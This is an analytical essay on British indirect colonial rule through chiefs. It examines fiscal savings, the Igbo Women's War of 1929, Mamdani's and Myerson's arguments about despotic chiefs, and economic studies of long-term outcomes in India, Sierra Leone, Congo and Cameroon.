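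Colonial governments also moved costs from the central budget to the native treasuries, which looks like a saving if only the central budget is counted. From the 1930s, Africans demanded more schools and clinics, and handing these to local authorities let the central government respond without paying for all of them itself. Officials in Nyasaland refused to transfer a service until the local budget could cover it in full. By the end of the colonial period, local authorities accounted for more than 20 per cent of all government spending in Nigeria and Uganda, and between 5 and 10 per cent in most other British colonies.

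### The people who were governed

Frankema measures taxation in days of work by dividing a colony's tax revenue per head by the daily wage of an unskilled male worker in town. In Nigeria the result was about 4 days a year before the First World War and 4.7 in 1938. In 1938 the average for eight British colonies in Africa was 14.6 days, and in 1937 the average for 34 territories across the British Empire was 21.3.

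By this measure Nigerians paid very little tax, but it understates their burden. Most people were farmers, who often earned less than a labourer in town. Frankema's study, like most studies of colonial taxation, relies on central government accounts, which leave out the native treasuries that raised about a quarter of Nigeria's public revenue in the 1940s. Including them would add a third or more to the Nigerian figure, but it would still be well below the average.

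Nigeria's taxes were so light mainly because of trade, not indirect rule. Uganda also relied on chiefs and had almost as few administrators for its population, but its people paid the equivalent of 14.5 days' work. West African governments could collect customs duties at the ports, cheaply and with little risk of revolt, and these fell partly on people who could afford imported drink, tobacco and cloth. Excluding customs duties, taxes came to about one day's work in Nigeria and nine in Uganda. East African governments depended far more on flat taxes on each person, which were hardest on the poor. A labourer in Nyasaland paid about 6 per cent of his income in head tax, while a senior clerk paid 3.8 per cent of his in all direct taxes.

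Treasury records also left out some of what people had to give. Some chiefs demanded gifts and contributions, like the minor emir who made his village heads help pay for his marriage. Native authorities also used forced labour to build and maintain roads. Bolt and Gardner could not measure how much forced labour was used, because the British government obscured the practice to appear to comply with international agreements such as the 1926 Convention on Slavery.

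Better records survive for the French colonies, where the economic historian Marlous van Waijenburg valued compulsory labour at the wage the government would otherwise have had to pay. Counting that labour as revenue doubled the total in some places. Cogneau and colleagues think the valuation is probably too high, since it uses the average wage of unskilled government workers. Even at a much lower value, the labour would amount to a large hidden tax. The British equivalent can't be assumed to be small just because officials kept quiet about it.

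### Disputes over custom

The historian Sara Berry (1992), in *Hegemony on a Shoestring*, described another problem that small budgets caused in early British rule of the Gold Coast, Nigeria, Kenya and Northern Rhodesia. Officials with little money or staff used chiefs because chiefs were cheaper than Europeans, and hoped that governing by local custom would keep the peace. They then had to find out what the custom was. Few societies outside areas with a tradition of Islamic scholarship had written laws or histories, so officials had to ask people.

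British officials who asked about custom got conflicting answers. They imagined tribes with fixed boundaries and settled rules, but many communities had spent the nineteenth century migrating, fighting and changing allegiance. Several chiefs could cite a real precedent for the same claim. People also had a stake in the answer, because the official's version of custom could decide who was chief or who owned a piece of land. When a commission in Kenya questioned Chief Kinyanjui about an old land dispute, he replied, "What I said depends on whose witness I was."

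Officials could not settle these arguments for long, because they lacked the staff to enforce one version of custom. In the Gold Coast, the British had weakened the kingdom of Asante in 1896 by making separate treaties with chiefs who had been subordinate to its capital, Kumase. Farmers then planted cocoa across much of the region, which made the land far more valuable. A chief could collect rent from a cocoa farmer only if the farmer counted as a stranger, so chiefs disputed boundaries and who was subject to whom. In 1935, after long pressure from Kumase, the British restored its authority over many of its neighbours. Kumase's chiefs promptly claimed tribute from land that other people had been farming for decades.

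Other historians have argued that colonial officials invented African traditions and made them rigid. Berry thinks officials tried to do this but were too weak to succeed, and that indirect rule instead made authority less stable. Some officials saw an advantage in this instability. One wrote in 1930 that a riot against the government was very unlikely in his part of the Gold Coast, since disturbances there were always "faction fights".

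These quarrels made the government somewhat safer, and farmers paid for much of that safety. Chiefs spent heavily on land cases, and Richens notes that the expense ultimately fell on their subjects. Farmers also had to spend money on relationships that helped them defend their claims, which left less for their farms. Nobody has totalled these costs, and some of the disputes would surely have happened anyway once cocoa made land valuable. Berry's argument also fits Northern Nigeria less well, because the emirates had written law and established courts before the British came.

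### Few services or cheap rulers?

Indirectly ruled colonies may have been cheap because chiefs cost less than officials, or because their governments did very little. Mauritius, a sugar island in the Indian Ocean that the British ruled directly, provides a useful contrast. Frankema's figures for 1925, in pounds of 1913, show what each central government spent per head:

| Purpose | Nigeria | Mauritius |
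|---|---|---|
| Administration | £0.05 | £0.31 |
| Army, police and prisons | £0.04 | £0.26 |
| Education and health | £0.02 | £0.45 |
| Public works | £0.09 | £0.38 |
| Debt | £0.05 | £0.15 |
| Total | £0.25 | £1.55 |

More than half of the gap between the two totals comes from education, health and public works. Nigeria also spent much less on administration, but administration took a fifth of spending in both places. Including native treasuries would raise Nigeria's total, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. Mauritius was ruled directly, but it was also small, rich and easy to tax, so direct rule cannot explain all of the difference.

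The Gold Coast is harder to reconcile with the idea that ruling through chiefs made government cheap. The British relied on chiefs there too, but cocoa exports brought in customs revenue, and the government spent £1.30 per head in 1925, five times as much as the government of Nigeria.

Cogneau and colleagues come closest to a fair test by comparing British colonies with French neighbours that had similar geography, such as the Gold Coast and Côte d'Ivoire. Apart from Nigeria, the British colonies did not have smaller governments than their French neighbours. Administration also took a similar share of spending in both empires, a little over a quarter in the first two decades of the twentieth century and 11 per cent in 1955. But the French also governed through chiefs, so this compares two degrees of indirect rule. The neighbours also provided different services. In the 1930s, education took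 9.5 per cent of spending in the Gold Coast and 3.1 per cent in Côte d'Ivoire.

None of these studies compares the cost of the same courts, schools and roads under direct and indirect rule, so the saving from indirect rule itself remains unmeasured. The evidence fits better with Berry's view that governments relied on chiefs because they would not or could not spend much, and built few schools for the same reason.

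Nigeria may be an exception. In 1955 its governments spent 11 francs per head, in 1913 prices, compared with 32 in neighbouring Dahomey and 49 in French Cameroon. The Nigerian figure leaves out the native treasuries, but Cogneau and colleagues are confident that including them would not make up the difference. They suggest that either Lugard's system or the difficulty of administering so many people could explain the low spending, but they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

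## Did keeping familiar rulers make foreign rule legitimate?

Colonial officials expected people to accept foreign rule more readily when the orders came from their own rulers. But acceptance can mean several things. A farmer who pays tax to his chief may do so only because he fears prison, or he may believe that the chief has a right to the money. Even if he believes this, he may think that the British have no right to give the chief orders. High tax revenue and years without revolt are therefore much stronger evidence that people obeyed than that they believed in the chief's right to rule or accepted the power behind him.

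Lugard wanted taxes to appear to come from the chief. According to *Dual Mandate, Africa*, an encyclopedia article on his system, this worked, and people complied quickly. The article also describes failures in southern Nigeria. Yoruba kings in the south-west shared power with others who could restrain them. Lugard angered many Yoruba by raising some rulers above their customary rank, and discontent grew where rulers tried to collect the new taxes by force. In the south-east, most communities had no king whose authority the British could use, so the British had to create rulers.

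### How men became warrant chiefs

Most Igbo and Ibibio people in the south-east lived in self-governing villages and village groups. Njoku (2005), in *Colonial Political Re-Engineering and the Genesis of Modern Corruption*, describes long Igbo meetings that usually had no chairman and took no votes. Elders, age groups and other associations each discussed a question, and a decision could seldom take effect if one of them rejected it. Women held their own meetings. Some towns, such as Onitsha, had kings, but these kings also needed wide consent.

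The historian A. E. Afigbo explains how the British misunderstood these peoples' government in a chapter of *Groundwork of Nigerian History* (Ikime 1980). Officials assumed that these peoples had never developed a proper government, and that any government they had must centre on chiefs. The two assumptions contradicted each other, but both discouraged officials from studying the village assemblies. Officials also had little time for such study. Claude Macdonald, who set up a regular administration in 1891, arrived with six political officers, and travel inland was difficult.

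When officers asked villages to present their chiefs, some communities feared that the British would kill or enslave whoever came forward, so they sent slaves or criminals. Others thought the British wanted labourers and sent strong young men. In many places, officers picked someone without consulting anybody. The officers gave each man a certificate called a warrant, so these men became known as warrant chiefs.

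According to Afigbo, many of the warrant chiefs were the real heads of their villages, not impostors. But the British gave them far more power than any leader there had held before, and they became as corrupt and oppressive as the other chiefs. Better selection would therefore not have solved the problem.

The warrant chiefs of an area sat in a native court, which judged cases and made and enforced rules. A British officer often presided at district headquarters. Elsewhere the chiefs elected one of their own to preside for three months at a time. People could appeal the chiefs' decisions to the officer and then to a British judge. The first governors were proud of the system, partly because it was cheap.

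Lugard thought it inferior to what he had built in the north. After 1914 he stopped officers from presiding over the native courts and separated those courts from the British ones, so that lawyers could no longer bring a case before a judge. He also looked for paramount chiefs who could rule large areas alone, and tried to reduce the number of villages with a seat on the courts. His changes depended on close supervision by his officers, but many of them left to fight in the First World War.

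Court clerks gained from the change as much as chiefs did. Clerks could read, kept the records and interpreted between officers and villagers, who did not understand each other's languages. Njoku writes that clerks altered records and mistranslated evidence for whoever bribed them. Chiefs sold judgments and imprisoned innocent people. The money paid for zinc-roofed houses and their sons' school fees.

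### The decision to tax

After Lugard left, officers across the south-east reported that the government was losing touch with the people. In 1922 S. M. Grier, the official responsible for native affairs, blamed Lugard's changes and called for sweeping reform, but the government had too few staff to carry it out. Grier's assistant toured the region again and reported in 1923 that minor changes would do. The governor, Hugh Clifford, then decided that officers should quietly look for the traditional heads of villages and appoint them when warrant chiefs died or lost their posts. He also concluded that the courts were weak because they had no treasuries, and that the region therefore needed a direct tax.

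Officers in the area warned against the government's plan to use rules written for the northern emirates, which required detailed inquiries into what each community owned. They expected people to protest against the inquiries and to hate any tax that the warrant chiefs collected. Their superiors overruled them, and men began paying the tax in 1928. *Igbo Women's War*, another encyclopedia article, notes that officials had counted the men in Oloko, an Igbo town, in 1926 without telling them that the figures would be used for a tax.

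### The Women's War

In September 1929 Captain J. Cook, an Assistant District Officer, took temporary charge of the division that included Oloko. He found the tax lists muddled and ordered a new count, which this time included women, children and livestock. Women already helped to pay their husbands' tax, and they earned much of their money from palm oil. History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out* reports that prices for palm produce fell by up to 12 per cent in 1929 alone. New customs duties had also made imported goods more expensive.

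Okugo, the warrant chief at Oloko, sent a mission teacher, Mark Emeruwa, to do the counting. In late November Emeruwa told a woman called Nwanyeruwa, who was pressing palm oil, to count her animals. She asked him, "Was your mother counted?" They fought, and accounts differ over who seized whom by the throat. Women had already agreed to act if anyone confirmed that they would be taxed. They sent palm leaves around the neighbouring villages as a call for help, and thousands came to Oloko.

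The women punished Okugo by "sitting on" him, a custom in which a crowd sings and dances around a man's house day and night. They damaged the house and then took their case to the British. According to Perham's account, which Trask (2004) reprints in *Riot or Rebellion*, more than ten thousand people gathered outside the district office. The crowd demanded Okugo's cap of office, and the officer threw it to them. A court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison.

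This did not end the protest, because the women did not believe the assurances from chiefs and officers. Fifty of them took a train to Port Harcourt to question the Resident. They clearly knew that the tax came from the British, whatever the chief's part in it. They had obeyed Okugo while he held the warrant, but when they wanted him removed, they went to the British, who had issued it.

In December the protests spread through Owerri and Calabar provinces, an area with about two million people. Crowds attacked native courts in sixteen places and wrecked or burned most of them. They released prisoners, looted European stores and cut telegraph wires. On 15 December, at Utu Etim Ekpo, troops and police fired on women who ran towards them, killing eighteen.

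The worst shooting happened the next day at Opobo. The district officer had agreed to meet seven leaders, but the crowd grew to about 1,500. The women asked him to write down what he promised, then demanded the copies in envelopes with two-shilling stamps, apparently because they wanted something more binding than his word. Some of them struck at him with sticks, and the fence between him and the crowd began to give way. An army lieutenant shot one of the leaders dead with his revolver, and his men fired two volleys. According to The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women's War*, 31 women and one man died. At least one of them drowned, according to the official list.

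### What the inquiries recommended

The government afterwards punished whole communities by burning huts and destroying property. It also held two inquiries. Brown (2011) notes in an undergraduate thesis, *Transition to Modernity*, that the first heard mostly men, many of them officials and their African employees. The second, the Aba Commission of 1930, made more effort to hear women. The women's evidence was recorded through interpreters, and some of it was probably lost or changed in translation.

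Officials could not understand how the women had organised so quickly. The Colonial Secretary wrote that disturbances led by women were unknown in the Empire, although the commission's report described several from the 1920s, including one against market tolls. Almost all the chiefs the British had appointed were men, and officials had paid little attention to women's meetings.

The commission recommended that people choose native court members at town meetings, for fixed terms instead of for life. It also advised against assessing communities for a lump sum without their cooperation, and proposed pardons for Okugo and Emeruwa because they had been carrying out British orders. According to *Studies in Ibo political system*, officers finally investigated in the early 1930s how the Igbo had governed themselves. The government rebuilt the courts on lines closer to the old village councils, and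 a few women served on them. Njoku regards the reforms as modifications the British made only because the women had forced them to.

Perham thought that defects in the government largely caused the war, but she also saw it as an unconscious protest against European culture. The women gave more specific reasons. One witness, quoted in *Peasants, Depression, and Rural Revolts*, told the commission that the women refused to be taxed and wanted the government to stop taxing men as well.

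The difference between the south-east's false chiefs and the north's genuine emirs only partly explains why the south-east rebelled and the north stayed quiet. Northerners had paid taxes to their rulers before the conquest, whereas direct taxation was new to most people in the south-east. Even a respected chief might have faced protests if he had announced a new tax while incomes were falling. But he could probably have told the British beforehand that the count was a mistake, and the women would have had more reason to believe him when he said they would not have to pay.

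### Mamdani's local despots

Mahmood Mamdani's *Citizen and Subject* (1996) argues that the problem extended far beyond invented chiefs. Mamdani calls the system "decentralized despotism". It was decentralised because the colonial government left day-to-day power with many local chiefs. It was despotic because each chief made rules, enforced them and judged those who broke them, powers that precolonial societies had often divided. The chief answered to the District Officer, and the people he ruled had no regular way to remove him.

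This mattered most in taxation. Myerson (2019) summarises the system in *State-Building Lessons from the British Empire*. The local chief appointed the village headmen, who took over powers that had belonged to village councils. The chief therefore controlled both the assessment of taxes and the punishment of people who could not pay. A man who thought his tax too high had to complain to the authority that had set it. His only appeal beyond the chief was to the District Officer, who needed the chief to collect the money.

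The native courts of the south-east fit this description closely, since one body acted as court, executive and legislature. Afigbo found that genuine village heads abused the new powers as readily as men with no traditional claim. This also supports Mamdani, because the powers themselves seem to have been the main problem. Clifford's plan to find the "right" chiefs would have left those powers in place.

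The argument fits Kano less well. Village elders there divided the tax among households, and Islamic judges heard most cases, though they were the emir's judges. The emirs were also autocrats before the British arrived. Colonial rule may have made them less accountable, but it did not replace a village democracy with a despot, as it nearly did among the Igbo.

### What protection did to rulers

In the 1930s, Perham warned that Nigeria could not move towards democracy "while autocracy reigns in the parts", and wanted the native administrations to become more democratic before they joined in a federation. According to Myerson, she complained that colonial governments ignored or suppressed the democratic tendencies in most African societies and gave chiefs wide coercive powers without making them answerable to their communities.

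She also noticed that, over time, officials had less reason to care whether a chief was popular. When the British arrived with small forces, they needed leaders whom people would follow. Once they were secure, an unpopular chief could suit them better. If people's only remedy against him was to complain to the District Officer, the officer gained influence over everyone in the district.

Myerson, an economist, develops this into a general account of how foreign protection affects rulers. Few precolonial rulers faced elections, but they could lose power through violence, so each needed enough supporters willing to fight for him. Some places had a more orderly custom for removing rulers. In the Yoruba kingdom of Oyo, Njoku writes, a council could present a tyrannical king with an empty calabash, which meant that his people had rejected him and he had to kill himself or go into exile.

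Colonial peace weakened such threats. A chief could keep his office as long as a British officer recognised him, and troops would put down any revolt against him. In Myerson's view, this would have happened even if officials had been entirely neutral about local politics, without choosing bad chiefs or giving them new powers, because keeping the peace removed one of the main reasons rulers had for listening to their subjects. The Company's subsidiary alliances protected Indian princes in much the same way.

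The explanation is persuasive, but nobody has measured how attentive rulers were before and after the conquest. The threat of revolt had also protected people unevenly, since a ruler could safely ignore people too weak to fight, such as slaves. British protection did not remove every check on rulers, because people could still move away from a bad one.

### Did despotism contradict Lugard's principles?

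Myerson admires much of the British system and does not think it had to produce despots. He reads Lugard's principle of cooperation as requiring a District Officer to build a coalition of all the significant groups in his district. A single all-powerful chief would therefore violate the principle. In his view, officers should have helped each community form a representative council, which would choose a chief and hold him to account.

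Lugard's own conduct is hard to reconcile with this. In the south-east, many villages sat together on each native court, the closest thing to a council anywhere in Nigeria. Lugard tried to reduce the villages' representation so that chiefs who could control large areas would emerge. Myerson acknowledges in a footnote that Lugard searched there for men who could serve as autocratic chiefs. Lugard cared most about cooperation between British staff and local rulers, and a British officer could cooperate well with an autocrat.

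Myerson also suggests that officials preferred despots because a council that represented the people would have been a less reliable instrument of foreign domination. This seems right, and it weakens the defence of Lugard. His principles allowed accountable local government but did not require it, and he and his followers had a strong reason to avoid it.

The better argument for Myerson's position is that a government could have ruled through local councils, if it had accepted that they might reject its laws. The Aba Commission's proposal for town meetings and fixed terms came close to this. Perham admired a chief in Basutoland, now Lesotho, who wanted imperial laws to apply there only after his people's council had approved them.

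### Chiefs with aims of their own

In Mamdani's account, chiefs were powerful because the colonial state backed them. In north-east Congo, where the Belgians also governed through chiefs, official recognition often did not give chiefs enough power, and they used methods that the government had banned.

Among the Bali, a rainforest people, several titled men had traditionally shared the leadership of each village. The Belgians appointed chiefs and gave them medals. One of these chiefs, Mabilanga, was a former railway worker whose father had held the post because the group's real leader was afraid to meet colonial officials. In 1920 Mabilanga took over a neighbouring chiefdom after a court condemned its chief to death for murders committed by leopard-men, gangs of initiated killers disguised as leopards. Village notables had once had to approve the gangs' actions.

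Mabilanga then obtained leopard-men of his own to subdue his new subjects. He sent them against minority clans so that suspicion would fall on his rivals. The investigating officer heard his name many times but did not arrest him, because he believed Mabilanga was needed to keep order. The roads in his chiefdom were in good repair and the plantations were thriving. Another official's report led to his arrest in 1924, but the killings resumed after he returned. The district looked obedient to the Belgians, but much of that obedience came from a terror they had outlawed.

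Among the Azande, further north, the government's choice of chief had the opposite problem. In 1943 it deposed a chief called Basia and appointed a young man, Ukwatutu, instead of Komboyega, a senior member of the ruling family. The government had once banished Komboyega for spreading nebeli, an initiation society that supplied protective medicines and charms. Komboyega used nebeli to stop Ukwatutu's subjects from working for the new chief or paying him tax. An official complained that Ukwatutu would never control his chiefdom while Komboyega remained there.

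These cases come largely from colonial files, whose writers tended to see any secret society as a conspiracy. Still, they suggest that Mamdani's model describes what colonial governments wanted from chiefs more accurately than what some chiefs did. Mabilanga was despotic, but for his own purposes as well as the government's. Ukwatutu had the government's full backing but could not get people to obey him.

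### Trust along an old border in Cameroon

Researchers cannot easily tell from colonial records whether people believed in their chiefs' right to rule, because nobody carried out opinion polls. They can look for traces in what people think now. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (Gueyap Kounga, 2026) uses surveys from the 2010s by Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews people across Africa. In 18 former British colonies, 81 per cent of respondents said that they trusted traditional leaders somewhat or a lot, compared with 64 per cent in 13 former French colonies. But these countries differ in many ways besides who colonised them.

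Cameroon allows a closer comparison. British and French forces captured it from Germany during the First World War and divided it in 1916. The British governed their part together with Nigeria and set up native authorities. In 1961 the southern portion of the British territory voted to join the former French territory, so the old colonial border now runs inside one country. Much of the stretch of border used in the study crosses the Grassfields, a highland region where both sides had similar, strong chiefdoms before the partition.

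Gueyap Kounga compared 454 people living near this line. Those on the formerly British side were 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to trust traditional leaders, depending on which other differences the analysis adjusts for, such as distance from the line, education, religion and living conditions. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small. With all the adjustments, the gap is 26 points, with a margin of error from about 12 to 41 points, and Gueyap Kounga notes that a more cautious method would widen that range.

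The paper also compares people near the national borders between British and French West Africa, and finds a gap of 13 to 20 points. This comparison adds less support than it seems to, because the border sample includes 16,900 of the 20,532 West African respondents, so it is not really a comparison of close neighbours, and because different governments have ruled the two sides since independence.

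Gueyap Kounga thinks the likeliest explanation is how the two empires used chiefs. The French made chiefs collect taxes and recruit forced labour, which continued until 1946, and could dismiss them at will. The British let chiefs keep more of their work judging disputes and allocating land. If so, ruling through chiefs reduced their legitimacy, more under the French than under the British. Across all 31 countries, 51 per cent of respondents in former British colonies had contacted a traditional leader in the past year, compared with 19 per cent in former French ones. People who trust chiefs therefore also seem to contact them, although these figures are not specific to Cameroon.

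Several other explanations remain possible:

- The two sides of the line also inherited different languages of schooling and different legal traditions.
- The English-speaking regions have been politically marginal since 1961, and their people may have turned to chiefs as a counterweight to a distant government.
- People have moved across the line for sixty years, and those who value chiefs may have settled where chiefs were stronger.
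- One of the two survey rounds took place in 2018, during an armed conflict in the English-speaking regions that could have strengthened attachment to local institutions. The paper does not yet test the earlier round separately, and says that any causal claim requires this.

The gap is large enough to take seriously, and Letsa and Wilfahrt's earlier border comparison pointed in the same direction. So far, the evidence that people on the British side trust chiefs more is stronger than the evidence that indirect rule is the reason. Even if indirect rule is the reason, British rule may only have damaged trust less than French rule did.

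Gueyap Kounga also warns that trust in chiefs does not show that they govern well. Kate Baldwin's *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* (2016) explains this trust favourably, arguing that chiefs expect to stay in their communities for a long time and so have an interest in bringing them roads, schools and other improvements. Mamdani would see the trust as deference to an authority that people can't remove, and in Sierra Leone researchers have found more respect for chiefs in places where they face less competition and development is worse. A survey answer cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show what people's grandparents thought of the British, since a chief could have earned their trust by obstructing the District Officer as easily as by obeying him.

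## Were people governed indirectly better or worse off?

People can trust a chief and still be poor under him. To measure how indirect rule affected living standards, economists have compared schools, roads, health and wealth in places that colonial powers governed in different ways. Their results seem to conflict. In India, districts that princes had once governed ended up with more schools and roads than districts the British had governed directly. But in Sierra Leone, Congo and other parts of India, researchers found lasting harm where intermediaries faced few checks.

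### Princes and British officials in India

By 1950, the princely states within India's borders had joined the new country, and they have since had the same laws and administration as the areas the British had ruled directly. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, Iyer (2010) asked whether the two groups of areas developed differently.

British districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields than the princely states, but the British had tended to annex better farmland. Their districts received about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, against 1,080 in the princely states, and less of their land was barren. To isolate the effect of British rule, Iyer therefore needed annexations that were unrelated to land quality.

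Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognise adopted heirs and claimed a state for the East India Company if its prince died without a natural heir. Earlier governors-general had usually accepted adoptions, and the British gave up Dalhousie's policy after the mutiny of 1857. Whether a prince died without a natural heir while the policy was in force was largely a matter of chance, so chance largely determined which states it brought under direct rule.

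Eight princes in Iyer's data died without a natural heir while Dalhousie was governor-general. The East India Company annexed four of their states, Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. The other four remained under princely rule for reasons outside Dalhousie's control. For example, the Company's directors in London stopped him from annexing Karauli, and his successor gave back Ajaigarh.

Iyer compared districts in these eight states with districts in other states that the British had not annexed before 1848. In the 1981 and 1991 censuses, the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 percentage points lower in the eight states, after allowing for geography. But some of the eight were never annexed, and Dalhousie annexed three other states on different grounds, so an heirless death raised the chance of annexation by about 67 points, not 100. Dividing 13.4 by 0.67 gives the estimated effect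 of annexation itself, a reduction of about 20 points.

This was a large gap, since only 43 per cent of villages had a good road. By the same method, annexed districts had 37 per cent fewer villages with a middle school and 70 per cent fewer with a basic health centre. Their farms were no more productive, and in the early 1990s their poverty rate was nearly 40 per cent higher and their infant mortality a third higher.

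A ruler's death without an heir might have harmed a state in ways other than annexation, perhaps through a struggle over the succession. Iyer checked this by looking at states whose rulers died without heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed states for this reason. These deaths made no clear difference to most facilities, although fewer villages in those states had primary schools.

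The main weakness is the small sample of only eight states. Iyer calculated that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in overall facilities about one time in twenty, and a gap as large as the one in middle schools about one time in seven. The differences also become much smaller when districts are compared within the same modern Indian state. The difference in roads, for example, drops from 13.4 points to 2.5. Annexation may still have done harm, but probably less than the headline figures indicate.

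### Landlords in British India

Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer's *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (2005) compares the landlord districts of British India with those where cultivators paid the land tax directly or villages paid it jointly. *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) describes that study and extends it with newer data.

Officials might have given landlords the poorer or the richer districts, which would bias a comparison with other districts. To reduce this problem, Banerjee and Iyer used the date the British took control of each district's land revenue. Between 1820 and 1856, official opinion favoured doing without landlords. After the mutiny, the British wanted the support of large landlords and became more willing to use them.

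From 1956 to 1987, districts without landlords irrigated about 6.5 percentage points more of their farmland than landlord districts, used more fertiliser and had higher yields. Myerson notes that the landlord areas also had higher infant mortality. In Iyer and Weir's data for 1988 to 2011, yields of 13 major crops were still about 20 per cent higher in the districts without landlords. But when they used the date of British control to correct for differences between districts, only the advantage in wheat was clear in these later years.

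The timing makes the result harder to explain. Landlord districts were more productive than the others in the colonial period and fell behind only in the late 1960s, when high-yielding seeds reached India. By then India had been independent for two decades, and many states had passed laws to abolish landlords' role as intermediaries. So the later gap can't directly measure what landlords did to farming while they held power.

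*Persistent effects of colonial land tenure institutions* (Ratnoo, 2024) uses village records to offer a partial explanation. Villages without landlords got preferential access to public investment in the early decades after independence, while people in former landlord villages had less private wealth to invest. The former landlord villages were still poorer in 2012. On this account, the distribution of wealth and influence that landlords left behind mattered when new technology arrived.

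### Did the Indian gaps last?

Iyer and Weir also followed the facilities in Iyer's first study through the censuses of 2001 and 2011. They found no statistically significant difference between annexed and princely districts by 2011. The 20-point gap in roads had disappeared, and the gap in middle schools had fallen from about 9 points in 1991 to less than 1. The result for high schools is less certain, because the estimated gap in 2011 was 8 points, about as large as before, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the published version (2025), they add that the gaps in poverty, health and educational attainment have also narrowed.

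They credit government programmes to equalise access to facilities. In the 1970s, for instance, the Minimum Needs Programme aimed to put a primary school and safe water within a mile of every village. Farming policy was less targeted. In the podcast *The long shadow of British rule* (Phillips and Iyer, 2026), Iyer reported that former landlord areas were still 17 per cent behind in wheat yields and that the gap in fertiliser use had widened. The government had subsidised fertiliser for everyone, without prioritising the districts that had fallen behind.

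Given these findings, direct rule may have held back the districts in the 2010 study for decades, but the damage was not permanent. Other research also makes it hard to call the princely states better off in general. Iyer and Weir cite one study that found faster growth in the princely states, measured by the brightness of lights at night. Others found more private investment, more cooperation among citizens, greater empowerment of women and less inequality between castes in the districts that the British had ruled directly.

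### Sierra Leone's ruling families

In 1896 the British declared a protectorate over the interior of Sierra Leone and put paramount chiefs in charge of local government. A council of local notables elected each chief for life, but only members of recognised "ruling families" could stand. In *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2014) asked whether chiefs governed better where more families could compete for the post. They interviewed elders in all 149 chiefdoms to reconstruct these families' histories.

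The quarter of chiefdoms with the least competition had an average of 1.8 ruling families, and the quarter with the most had 7.7. Moving from the first group to the second was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in literacy, which averaged 37 per cent, and similar increases in primary and secondary schooling. The share of people working outside agriculture, which averaged 11 per cent, was 2.3 points higher. Children were also healthier and housing was better.

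Where more families competed, a candidate had to satisfy more people to win, and a family that abused the office was more likely to lose it at the next election. In Lower Banta in 2009, voters replaced the ruling Margai family because they thought the last chief had favoured his relatives in legal disputes. Competition also seems to have limited chiefs' control over land. Where there were fewer families, chiefs had more say over who could farm or sell it, especially over people born elsewhere.

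Families did not always compete to govern well. In some diamond-producing chiefdoms, elections were partly contests over which family would control the best diggings.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that accidents often determined how many ruling families a chiefdom had, although the number was not random. In Koya, a chief died without a son in 1920, and serving as regent helped another family establish its right to rule. Koya now has three ruling families, while nearby Simbaru, where the same family always had a male heir, still has only one. Chiefdoms with more families had not paid higher taxes in the 1890s, which suggests that they were not already richer. The analysis allows for slight differences in their distance from the railway and the main towns, but some unrecorded difference could still explain part of the result.

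The study gives good reason to think that competition improved indirect rule. But it compares chiefs only with other chiefs, so it can't show whether British officials would have governed better.

### Chiefs and rubber quotas in Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in large areas of the north. He held a majority stake in both. The companies could use force and collect taxes, which people paid in rubber.

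Company agents counted the men in each village and set a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. In one area, men spent around ten days out of every fourteen in the forest looking for it. The agents had financial incentives to collect more. Armed sentries, mostly recruited from other parts of Congo, enforced the quotas by taking hostages, flogging and killing. They jailed chiefs whose villages fell short and killed or replaced those who refused to cooperate. In July 1902, 44 chiefs were in prison around a single company post. The head sentry in a village often took over the chief's role in settling disputes.

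*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) examined whether these 14 years of company rule still affected people a century later. The borders of the two concessions followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside and just outside should have been similar beforehand. Surveys from 2007 and 2014 showed that people just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling (the average was about five) and 26 per cent less wealth. Women and children there were also shorter for their age.

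To learn about the chiefs, Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old border whose residents came from both sides. Chiefs in villages inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and more likely to have inherited their position. They also did less to maintain roads and schools or settle conflicts. But people whose families came from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that people learned to rely on one another because they could not rely on their chiefs.

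A river basin might differ from its surroundings for reasons unrelated to rubber, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison at the edges of Congo's other major basins. They found greater harm at the concession borders than at most of these edges. They have no figures on how many people fled during the rubber years. The departure of the most capable people could explain part of the gap, but they calculate that such migration would need to have been very high to explain all of it.

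A more serious problem for the question of indirect rule is that the study cannot show how much harm control through chiefs would have caused without violence. People inside the concessions suffered forced labour, hunger and killing as well as control through chiefs, and the study measures the effect of all of these together.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. The first Indian study compares rule by princes with rule by British officials. The second compares tax collection through landlords with other ways of collecting tax under British rule. Neither African study compares rule by chiefs with rule by colonial officials.

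The two Indian studies are also consistent with each other. Iyer found that the princely districts' advantage was mainly over British districts with landlords. Where the ruler had taxed cultivators directly, princely and British districts showed no statistically significant difference. So the evidence that princes did better than landlords is stronger than the evidence that they did better than British officials working without landlords.

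The intermediaries also held power on very different terms:

| Intermediary | Rivals for the position | Main reason for losing it | What the dominant power took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian prince | Usually his own relatives | Serious misrule | Tribute of 0 to 28 per cent of revenue |
| Landlord in British India | None while he paid | Failure to pay the land tax | Land tax, fixed permanently in some areas |
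| Chief in Sierra Leone | Other ruling families, if any | Few, as he ruled for life | A tax on houses |
| Chief in a Congo concession | Outsiders chosen by the company | Failure to deliver rubber | Most of the men's working time in some areas |

Competition explains the differences within Sierra Leone but not the results as a whole. Indian princes inherited their thrones and faced no elections, yet their districts did comparatively well. In Congo, chiefs could easily lose their positions, but their replacements had to satisfy the same company.

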